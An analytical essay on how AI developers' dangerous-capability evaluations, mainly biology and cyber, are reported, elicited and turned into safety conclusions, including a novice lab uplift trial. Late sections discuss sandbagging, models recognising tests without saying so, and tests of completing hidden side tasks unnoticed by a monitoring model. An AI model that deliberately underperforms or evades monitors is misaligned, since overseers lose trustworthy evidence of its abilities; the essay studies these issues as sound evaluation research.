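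OpenAI (2026) has published a dated changelog for its GPT-6 Astra card. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after the launch, it added a note that some of its alignment tests had changed, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. A week later it added an appendix on a new line of agents that run on Astra. Because the company revises the card, a criticism of one edition may not apply to the next.

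In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed several reports, including Google's on Gemini 3, which they credit with detailed sections on training data, safety evaluations and risks from advanced models. They consider OpenAI's GPT-5 report the most extensive on safety tests and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 report the most finely detailed overall. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80% on the paper's automated scoring system.

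These scores are much higher than STREAM's because the standard is easier to meet. Three language models vote on whether a company's public documents cover a topic in detail, only mention it or omit it. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk counts for 5% of the total and cyber risk for another 5%, so a company could publish nothing on either and still score 90%. A section can also be detailed but uninformative, which was thezvi's complaint about the safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

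Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. But Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on dozens of kinds of disclosure, found that average transparency had fallen, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). These observations could both be correct because the trend depends on the subject, and developers were most secretive about training data and computing power.

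### Which omissions secrecy can justify

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. A sample question might give a reader hints about making a weapon, and a full account of how testers got past the safeguards might help an attacker do the same. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. Elicitation methods may also be commercially valuable.

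McCaslin and colleagues tried to allow for this by asking biosecurity specialists and people familiar with the companies' testing which criteria were too sensitive, then changing or dropping those. A report also loses no credit for omitting a hazardous detail if the company has shown it to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party vouches for it in the report. Reed and colleagues made the same allowance in their scoring.

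Many of the missing details could not have been dangerous to publish. Confidence intervals and the number of test runs would not help anyone make a weapon. The expert scores missing from Google's report were already in published papers, where Reed and colleagues found them. Haste or a lack of interest is a more plausible explanation for omissions like these than caution.

A company could publish one question from a test with little risk of spoiling it, though that risk is a strong reason not to publish them all. To avoid even the small risk, the company could write an extra question of the same type, publish that one, and leave it out of the scoring.

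Secrecy is easiest to defend for elicitation, particularly for the methods testers use to defeat safeguards. But readers also need this information most, because a low score means little if the testers didn't try hard. An independent party's word is a reasonable substitute if the party explains what it examined and whether it thought the effort was adequate, rather than just confirming that it has seen the details.

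## What a test score shows without a fair comparison

In its June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model's scores on six biology and chemistry tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model did somewhat better than the old ones on every test, but not whether it performed like a student or like a specialist.

Google's chart suggested modest progress from one model to the next. Reed and colleagues redrew it with published expert scores added. The new chart showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of Google's six tests and plausibly matched them, within the margin of error, on the other three.

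One of the six comparisons is unfair to the experts. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, Google let the model choose a single answer, while the experts had taken a harder version that requires selecting every correct answer. They would probably have done better on Google's version, so the new chart overstates how well the model compares with them on that test. Reed and colleagues point this out themselves and mention no such mismatch for the other five.

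Comparisons with an older model have some value. If the older model was clearly harmless and the new one is barely more capable, the new one is probably harmless too. But a developer could repeat that argument at every release while its models crossed a threshold in small steps. Comparing each model with a fixed reference point, such as the experts' score, shows the accumulated change.

### Which people to compare with

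Reed and colleagues suggest that the experts' score can serve as a natural cutoff, with models below it presumed to lack the dangerous capability. This works better for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold than for OpenAI's High threshold in biology. CB-2 is about replacing scarce specialists, so a model that knows much less than ordinary specialists presumably falls short of it. High is about helping novices, and a model could know less than a virologist and still be very useful to a novice, so a score below the experts' would not rule out that the model reaches High.

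Readers also need the experts' score, because it can be surprisingly low. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, even though they could use the internet and answered questions only in their own sub-areas. A model that scored 40% would nearly double the specialists' score, even though 40% would look weak on a school exam. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, cite the 22.1% average to show how hard the test is.

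Some newer reports include a human comparison, though not always on equal terms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that every model tested beat the experts on another SecureBio test, about human pathogens, with the models scoring from 48.3% to 61%. But each expert answered only a subset of the questions, selected for that expert, while the models were scored on the full set. If the selected questions suited the experts, the comparison, if anything, favored the experts.

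### One correct answer or all of them

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) uses a geography question to show why a test's format matters. Many people who could not name the capital of Laos would pick it out from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. A right answer to either version is some evidence of what a person knows, but it is much weaker evidence when the question is multiple-choice. Batalis, a biochemist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the same caution to models that do well on multiple-choice tests.

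The two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test differ in a similar way. In the easier version, the model picks one answer, and a random guess among four options would be right a quarter of the time. In the version SecureBio recommends, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects exactly the correct ones. Four statements allow 16 combinations and ten allow 1,024, so guessing rarely succeeds.

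OpenAI used the easier version in its report on o3 and found no difference between o3 and an earlier model, o1. SecureBio later tested both models with the harder version and found a clear gap.

| Model | Choosing one answer | Finding all correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

On the harder version, o3 got about a quarter more questions right than o1. The easier version could hide this difference. Suppose o1 can identify one clearly correct statement but can't reliably judge the rest, while o3 can judge them all. Both models would get the mark if the question requires a single answer, but only o3 would if it requires every correct statement. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may be saturated.

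The format also affects the comparison with people. The experts scored 22.1% on the harder version, and o3 scored about twice that on the same version. A reader who compared the published expert score with a score of 59% on the easier version would overestimate the lead over humans, at almost three to one. In this case, the easier format also hid the progress between two models.

The change in format may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI had used an early edition of the test with slightly different questions. The company could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report. Reed and colleagues make the smaller criticism that OpenAI named the format without explaining how it might affect the result. OpenAI did explain this for its open-ended version of ProtocolQA.

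### Anthropic's advice on building tests

Anthropic has since given other developers similar advice. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The company also admits that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

Anthropic's advice is mostly about testing a model's propensity to cause harm, meaning whether it responds well to a given request, "rather than measuring specific capabilities". A dangerous-capability evaluation instead measures what the model could do if someone got it to cooperate.

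Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that results can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even on how the answer options are arranged. Anthropic wants developers to report statistical uncertainty and document their settings so that others can repeat the test. Its own report on Claude Opus 4, eighteen months earlier, gave no confidence intervals for the virology test.

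Switching to open-ended questions means someone has to grade the answers, and developers increasingly use another AI model for this. Anthropic warns that such graders may overlook harmful information or favour longer answers, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The company recommends checking them against human experts. Multiple-choice tests avoid this source of error, so developers have to weigh the realism of open-ended questions against more reliable grading.

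Anthropic also asks developers to check that a test has what researchers call construct validity, meaning that it measures what they care about. Its example is a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail a person in crisis. For biology tests, the question is whether a model that answers correctly would help someone make a weapon.

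### Whether written tests measure real danger

Ho and Berg examined the biological tests of eight AI developers with this problem in mind. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were the Virology Capabilities Test, parts of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench (which includes ProtocolQA), and WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge.

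Ho and Berg consider the virology test by far the most informative of these, because its questions are about practical problems and are not supposed to be answerable from the internet. Many WMDP questions seemed to them closer to a science quiz. ProtocolQA's questions use published procedures with errors inserted, and Ho and Berg doubt that these resemble the errors people make in a real laboratory. An attacker could also look up the correct procedure. Batalis makes the related point that spotting an inserted error is different from helping someone work out why an experiment failed.

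According to Ho and Berg, a low score on tests such as LAB-Bench and WMDP is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is very hard to interpret. By mid-2025, models had largely saturated both tests, so developers could no longer expect the low scores that would have been reassuring.

A high score is ambiguous partly because written tests leave out the physical work. Sceptics of the danger stress tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words, such as how to keep cells free of contamination. They also point out that making a virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg take both objections seriously but think they may be overstated. Many people already have access to laboratories, and virologists don't seem to regard hands-on skill as much more important than the other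 obstacles.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge and use inadequate tests, and so may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case is evidence that a determined person can manage difficult laboratory work, but it is weaker evidence about viruses, which require living cells and different techniques. We also don't know from one success how many others tried and failed.

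In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found the research on biological risk from AI immature and often speculative, and saw no sign of immediate danger from the models of the time. SecureBio, which built the virology test, has not claimed to know how scores translate into real-world risk. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *SecureBio AI*, a review of the organisation's work, that this "remains an open question".

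### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were given goals but no procedures, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

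The tasks modelled reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. In the core sequence of tasks, participants had to keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assemble two pieces of DNA, and produce a virus of a type used in gene therapy. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all without safety classifiers. Reed and colleagues examined the reports on these models, so the trial gives some idea of what their test scores meant in practice.

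Four people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models made people less likely to succeed. But the models also didn't produce the large improvement that many people had expected, including the researchers and the panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) surveyed for a companion study.

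| Completed the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes everything from a reduction in success of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The researchers chose this analysis after the low completion rates had become clear, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

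Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a real attempt with no deadline, that extra progress might eventually lead to success.

The cell-growing result gives some support to Brent and McKelvey. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. The DNA task went badly because the models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These mistakes had nothing to do with the participants' manual skill.

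### Two criticisms of the same scores

OpenAI's o3 is a good example for critics who think that companies play down alarming results. OpenAI reported four biology tests for the model. It said that the first was close to saturation, and on the other three o3 matched or clearly beat the experts. But OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* points out that the company didn't explain how it got from the scores to that conclusion. According to the post, the scores suggested that o3 had dangerous abilities and certainly didn't rule them out.

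The trial supports the other criticism, that written tests overstate how much models help in practice. Novices with access to models that could outscore virologists on troubleshooting questions still rarely finished the work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, may be unable to write a precise question or notice a bad answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

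Both criticisms can be right. OpenAI's conclusion about o3 may well have been true, and the trial is some evidence for it. But the trial ended four months after OpenAI published its report in April 2025, and the results came out six months after that. When OpenAI published the report, it had high scores and no published evidence of this quality that high scores meant little in a laboratory. If it was relying on a gap between test scores and laboratory performance, it should have said so and given its reasons.

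The same uncertainty can also justify caution. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to add protections to Claude Opus 4 because the tests could not rule out that possibility.

### What the trial can show about later models

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they split the work into separate tasks, so the results could overstate what a novice can achieve. But a real attacker might also have more than eight weeks, stronger motivation and better AI tools.

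The upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models and users of mid-2025. Some of the obstacles were model errors, such as incorrect DNA sequences, and better models could remove them. Hong and colleagues mention newer specialised systems that make fewer errors of this kind. Other obstacles may persist, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which participants may have learned more easily from videos than from text. The trial didn't measure how much of the gap would remain with a 2026 model. It does show that beating experts on a written test is not enough to establish a large benefit to novices, for later models as well as those tested.

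In September 2026, Anthropic said that 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 had been well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could not give the same assurance about its current models, as WHDH reported in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. That statement concerns skilled users, whom the trial did not study.

Running a new trial for every model would be slow and expensive. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that uplift studies are the strongest evidence but defends written tests as useful, if weaker, evidence. Ho and Berg suggest that developers run laboratory studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, and use cheaper tests in between. Each laboratory study would help show what scores on the cheaper tests mean.

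Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, with an exercise closer to real research than a question set. Expert teams used the model on open-ended scientific problems for 16 hours. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model saved time on plans that the graders didn't expect to work well.

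The time savings also depend on people's estimates of what would have happened without the model, which a control group is meant to measure. The 2025 trial gives a reason to be wary of such estimates. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with the models became less convinced that the models were helping.

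## Whether the tests brought out what the model can do

Poor elicitation tends to make a model look safer than it is. A company that wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs low scores, but a capable model can score low because it lacked a tool that an attacker would have, stopped too early, or gave a correct answer in a format that the grading software rejected. Stein-Perlman describes these problems in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* and points out that real users can fix them. High scores are more reliable, because a model that solved a task was able to do it, unless the answers had leaked or the grading was faulty.

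In an extreme case, Meta inferred from low scores on some cybersecurity tests that its models were not dangerous. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman believes that the model still had no dangerous cyber capabilities, so Meta's conclusion was probably true, but its test results did not support it.

### Anthropic's and METR's scores for the same model

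METR's RE-Bench is a set of seven machine learning problems that each take a human practitioner several hours. In one of them, the model has to speed up a training script without changing what the script produces. A score of 0 means the model did not improve on the poor solution it started from, and a score of 1 means it matched an expert's solution.

For its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, Anthropic ran a modified version of four of these problems, and the model averaged 0.24. Stein-Perlman says that its predecessor, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called Sonnet 3.6), scored 0.21, and that METR had previously got 0.51 from that older model on the same problems. METR's score for the older model was therefore 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, about ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic described the improvement between the models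 as "within the noise".

Anthropic warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because of differences in its internal infrastructure. It said it hoped to reduce these differences but did not explain what they were. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he says there may have been a good reason for this.

Different scoring methods may explain part of the gap. METR's published method for RE-Bench takes the best result from many runs, whereas Anthropic reported an average. If METR calculated its 0.51 by that method, the older model's typical run may have scored no higher for METR than for Anthropic. But a user who can try many times and keep the best result would still get better results from the model than Anthropic's average.

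A score of 0.51 would not by itself have overturned Anthropic's conclusion, since it is only about half of the expert's score. The company ruled out dangerous research ability mainly because the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. In one test of this, the model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. It succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, two short of Anthropic's cutoff of 20%, or six trials. Slightly better prompts or tools might have made that difference. The model was further from the cutoff in another test, on difficult software repairs, where its success rate was 23% and the cutoff was 50%.

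### How repeated attempts change a score

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of succeeding at a task each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The probability that all of *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt (*p* = 0.1) and makes ten independent attempts (*k* = 10), the probability that it fails all ten is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. It therefore has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

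| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99% |

Anthropic once planned to give its models ten attempts at each task and count a single success as a pass. It reasoned, in a passage Stein-Perlman quotes, that if a model passes one time in ten, a little more work would probably make it pass far more often. In the report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it instead averaged its results across attempts on the software repairs. On cyber challenges in the same report, it gave the model between 5 and 30 attempts and counted any success as a pass.

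Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro show how much this choice can matter. According to Stein-Perlman, Google first reported a score of about 0.15 on RE-Bench, its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the same model's score by allowing several attempts and got about 0.72, almost five times as high. Google's May 2025 model card gives the higher figure as 0.73.

The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) bases the calculation on a hypothetical user with 32 hours to spend on each problem, who could divide that time into 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. For the shorter runs, Google ran the model 64 times, repeatedly drew 43 runs at random, and recorded the best score in each draw. By this measure, Gemini's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions, depending on the problem.

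Google still concluded that the model was below its alert threshold for automated AI research. It had set that threshold above human performance because it expected AI systems to match people especially early on short problems that need little background knowledge. That is a sensible reason not to treat a score near 1 as proof that a model could replace a research team. But Google doesn't say what score would reach the threshold, so readers can't tell how close the model's score of 0.73 was.

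Google also allowed multiple attempts in its cyber tests. On a new set of challenges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts at each one and the other models had 10 to 30. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 40% chance of solving a challenge within 10 attempts and a 79% chance within 30. Some of the improvement Google reported over its older models may therefore come from the extra attempts. When a company is trying to rule out a danger, overestimating a new model's abilities is safer than underestimating them, but it makes the trend across models harder to read.

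### When extra attempts would not help an attacker

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened on the others. This fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. The model averaged 23% on Anthropic's software repairs. If it had a 23% chance on each attempt at every problem, ten attempts would solve about 93% of them. If it solved the same 23% every time, ten attempts would still solve only 23%. Both cases have the same average, so a company should also report how many problems the model solved at least once.

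Biological design may be closer to the second case. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that the model tended to produce the same design however people prompted it. Asking it for ten designs would then give far fewer than ten independent chances of a good one.

Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker. If the attacker tells the model about an error message from one attempt, the next is more likely to succeed, and the formula would then underestimate what the model can do.

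Even if one attempt in ten succeeds, the attacker has to know which one. This is easy in a capture-the-flag challenge, because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. It is also easy when the task is to speed up a program, since anyone can time it. One RE-Bench problem hides the score from the model, so Google used the average result there instead of the best.

A novice with ten protocols for growing a virus would lack the expertise to recognise the correct one and would have to try them in a laboratory, where each failure would use up weeks and materials. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues often received incorrect genetic sequences from their models, and more answers would have been little use to someone who couldn't check them. An expert could discard most of the bad protocols by reading them. The number of attempts an evaluation should count therefore depends on the expertise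 of the person in the threat model as well as on the task.

An attacker looking for a flaw in their own copy of some software can fail thousands of times unnoticed, but failed attempts inside a bank's network may alert its defenders.

### The RNA design task

One of the automated tests in Anthropic's September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1 is on designing RNA sequences. The model receives a set of sequences, each with a score from an experiment that is not described to it. It must predict the scores of other sequences, then design new ones that score as high as possible. Anthropic treats the task as an early indicator of whether a model can design new biological sequences, an ability that would help with many ways of making a weapon. It says that doing well on the task is necessary for that ability but does not prove it.

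Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that worked with Anthropic on the test, had already given it to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Anthropic ran the model on the test eight times.

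MCNAIR objected that this comparison might underestimate the model. It priced one million tokens at $50 and an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. But at those prices, two to three hours of an expert's time would cost $300 to $750, which is 6 to 15 times the cost of the tokens. MCNAIR does not show how it arrived at the lower range.

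The $50 is also a maximum, because it counts all of the million tokens as output. IntuitionLabs lists the price of Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, as $50 per million output tokens and $10 per million input tokens. If half of the million tokens were input, the cost would fall to $30 and the ratio would rise to between 10 and 25. All eight runs would have cost up to $400, which is within the range for one expert. But Anthropic's benchmarks use the model's average over the eight runs, so the extra runs gave the model no advantage in the comparison.

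The comparison can also be made by time instead of cost, and by that measure the model and the people had roughly equal allowances. Equal time makes sense for testing whether the model performs like a strong job candidate. It makes less sense for ruling out CB-2, which is about a team with millions of dollars. Such a team would spend more than $50 if more computing power produced better designs. MCNAIR is right that, whatever the exact cost ratio, Anthropic should give the model a larger budget or show how its score changes with the budget.

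In one version of the task, Anthropic gave each model a larger budget of two million tokens and 24 hours of tool use, along with eight reports from an older model's attempts and their scores. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so its standard score was not the most it could achieve. But Anthropic changed the budget and supplied the reports at the same time, so readers can't tell which helped. The company also doesn't say how many standard runs used up their million tokens. If few did, more tokens alone would have made little difference.

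Better elicitation on this task probably wouldn't have reversed Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2. The model already scored above the 90th percentile of the human participants at prediction, and one of its eight runs beat the best participant. Anthropic says the model matches the top performers in the job market. The company reached its conclusion mainly because experts found weaknesses in the model's open-ended work, which this task doesn't measure.

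### Training a model to be dangerous

OpenAI needed a stronger form of elicitation in 2025, when it prepared to release its gpt-oss-120b model with open weights. Anyone could then download the model and train it further, so testing it as released would not show how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI therefore tried to make the model dangerous itself, using what it called malicious fine-tuning: it trained the model not to refuse and gave it extra training relevant to biology and cyberattacks.

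METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the research paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on another model, o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Run further checks on ProtocolQA | Fixed an earlier version that had overestimated performance, and retested all the models |
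| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory protocols in which o3 had deliberately inserted errors |
| Show how biology and cyber scores change with more computing power at the time of answering | Published this for one test |
| State what computing power, expertise and data a low-resource attacker would have | Defined its assumptions in the published paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only not to refuse |
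| Explain what would qualify a model as High | Described a "holistic process", without publishing clear criteria |

METR treats the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. This is generous on computing power, because METR had asked for results in both biology and cybersecurity and OpenAI published them for one test. METR's table shows eight of the 17 recommendations as implemented and says that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) put the number at nine. OpenAI adopted most of the advice on elicitation but only two of the six suggestions for additional tests.

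Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA because o3, a model already close to High in biology, had beaten the experts on the other three biology tests but not on that one. If special training had pushed gpt-oss-120b past the experts there too, OpenAI would have had much less reason to call it safe. The correction to ProtocolQA also shows that faulty tests can overstate a model's ability, so METR's advice made the results more accurate in both directions.

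The review was narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. The threat model covered only attackers with few resources. It left out, for example, a biology company that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result for others to build on. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft and the published paper, but says its conclusions did not change.

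Still, METR could get OpenAI to change the tests before the release, which critics who read only finished reports can't do. The same method would be useful for models whose weights aren't released, because someone who stole the weights could retrain those models too.

### How Anthropic documents elicitation in 2026

Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes elicitation mostly in general terms. For the tests of AI research ability, the company says it gave the model tools, studied its failures and improved the prompts. The Mythos 5.1 report is more specific about some tests. For the RNA task and another on the protein shells of viruses, it gives the token limit, the time allowed for tool use, the hardware and the number of attempts. MCNAIR could make its objection only because Anthropic had published these figures.

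The virus-shell task also shows the effect of different tools. Anthropic tested the model with no specialised software, with an existing program for analysing proteins, and with several datasets it could use to train its own. Anthropic gave the model 24 hours and two million tokens, and told it to keep working until it was confident that further effort wouldn't help. These conditions are much closer to how a determined user would work than those of the standard RNA task.

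Anthropic put still more effort into tests of whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without alerting another model that monitors it. The company used an automated search to find the most effective prompts, tried each one on every model, and reported the highest score. On one of these tests, LinuxArena, the search markedly raised the scores of all but one model. Mythos 5.1 also did better with extended reasoning turned off (about 22%) than with it on (13%), so testers can't assume that a model will do best with the most reasoning. Anthropic mentions no comparable search for the RNA task, where it says the model worked with "minimal prompting".

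Poor elicitation would do more damage in the human-run biology exercises, because they matter more to the CB-2 conclusion than the RNA score does. To avoid refusals, participants generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards. Anthropic suspects that this version was somewhat worse at the scientific work than the finished model. It says the finished model has similar weaknesses, but that the difference modestly reduces its confidence in the results.

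Anthropic reports that better prompts and software reduced some of the model's weaknesses, but gaps in its ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". This is the right kind of evidence for ruling out a capability, because it suggests the testers tried to fix those gaps and couldn't. It would be stronger if Anthropic described what the testers tried and for how long.

### Models that recognise a test

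All these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model may instead detect that it is being tested and do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Questions about weapons are easy to recognise as tests, since ordinary users seldom ask them. METR has published a dataset, MALT, of behaviour that makes evaluations less trustworthy, including sandbagging. Some of the examples occurred naturally and others were prompted.

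Anthropic checked Mythos 5.1 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by having another model grade 800 randomly chosen transcripts, 500 from biology tests related to CB-1 and 300 from cyber tests. None scored above 1 out of 10 for signs of sandbagging. This is some reassurance, but Anthropic calls the check "lightweight", and the sample did not include the automated tests for CB-2.

A check based only on transcripts could also miss a model that recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic found examples of this with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In one long simulated conversation about emotional support, the tool's output described a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. The model did not raise the possibility of a role-play or a test in its written reasoning until much later, and then only briefly. The model behaved well in that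 conversation, so this is no evidence of sandbagging, but someone reading only the earlier part of the transcript would have seen no sign that the model recognised a test. Mythos 5.1 is also among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Fine-tuning like OpenAI's of gpt-oss-120b may help, because rewarding correct answers should make it harder for a model to keep giving wrong ones. But it requires tasks whose correct answers the testers already know. They can write such tasks for known pathogens and planted security flaws, but a novel weapon may have no known answer to train on.

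## How developers get from scores to a conclusion of safety

A developer that trusts a score still has to explain why that score puts the model below a capability threshold. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly leave this explanation out, even where their models scored very well. The original reports largely support his argument. But o3's biology results were more mixed than he suggests, and OpenAI gave a reason for its low concern about cyberattacks that his post doesn't mention.

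A high score doesn't by itself contradict a conclusion of safety. In its report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out evaluations, where a poor result shows that the model lacks a dangerous capability, from rule-in evaluations, where a good result shows that the model has it. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out evaluations. A model that does well on one of them has shown one necessary skill but may still lack another. So a developer can report many high scores and still rule out the capability if it can name one necessary skill that the model lacks. Stein-Perlman in effect complains that the companies don't name that skill.

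### OpenAI's "on the cusp"

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports four tests and concludes that neither model reached High in biology, though several tests put the company's models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

| Test | Experts' score | o3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | None mentioned | Over 20% at each of five stages |
| Virology troubleshooting, choosing one answer | Average 40% | Above the average |
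| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Median 42%, consensus 54% | One version above the median, none above the consensus |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Above 63%, below 80% |

Stein-Perlman writes that o3 matched or substantially outperformed the experts on the last three. That depends on which expert score he means. On tacit knowledge, o3 did better than about four-fifths of the PhD scientists but worse than their consensus, presumably the score for their combined answers. On ProtocolQA, only a version with web browsing and no refusals beat the median scientist. The virology result is clearer, but it is hard to draw a conclusion from it because even the much older GPT-4o beat the experts' average. Either OpenAI's models had become dangerous long before o3, or beating virologists on this test is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

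OpenAI could have used the two consensus scores to argue that o3 still fell short of expert teams, but it didn't. That argument would have been incomplete because the High threshold is about help for novices. OpenAI didn't explain how troubleshooting scores relate to what a novice could do, or state the score at which it would have decided that the model had reached that threshold.

OpenAI had also used the "on the cusp" sentence two months earlier in its *Deep research system card*, and it acknowledges this in the o3 card. Deep Research ran on an early version of o3, so the two models may well have been about equally close to High. But OpenAI listed six main biology tests for Deep Research and only four for o3, having dropped BioLP-bench and a set of questions on hazardous knowledge. Because the wording stayed the same while the tests changed, readers can't tell whether o3 was any closer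 to the threshold than Deep Research.

### Google's bottleneck stages

Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro has a sounder form. In the passage Stein-Perlman quotes, the company says the model did not yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". If each of those stages is essential to making a weapon, a novice who depends on a model that reliably fails at one of them can't make the weapon, however well the model does at the others.

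Google mentioned open-ended red-teaming, which could have shown where the model fails, but shared no results from it. It did publish scores on six multiple-choice tests, and Reed and colleagues later found that the model had beaten or plausibly matched experts on all six. Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether Google believed that the model was weaker than a human expert, that it was safe even if it was stronger, or both.

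The "consistently or completely" standard may also be too demanding. Google's critical capability level concerns whether a model adds substantially to the expected harm from an attack. A group that can already do most of the work might need help with only one stage, and a model that gets that stage right half the time could be enough. Google would need to argue that partial, unreliable help adds little to the danger, but it doesn't make that argument.

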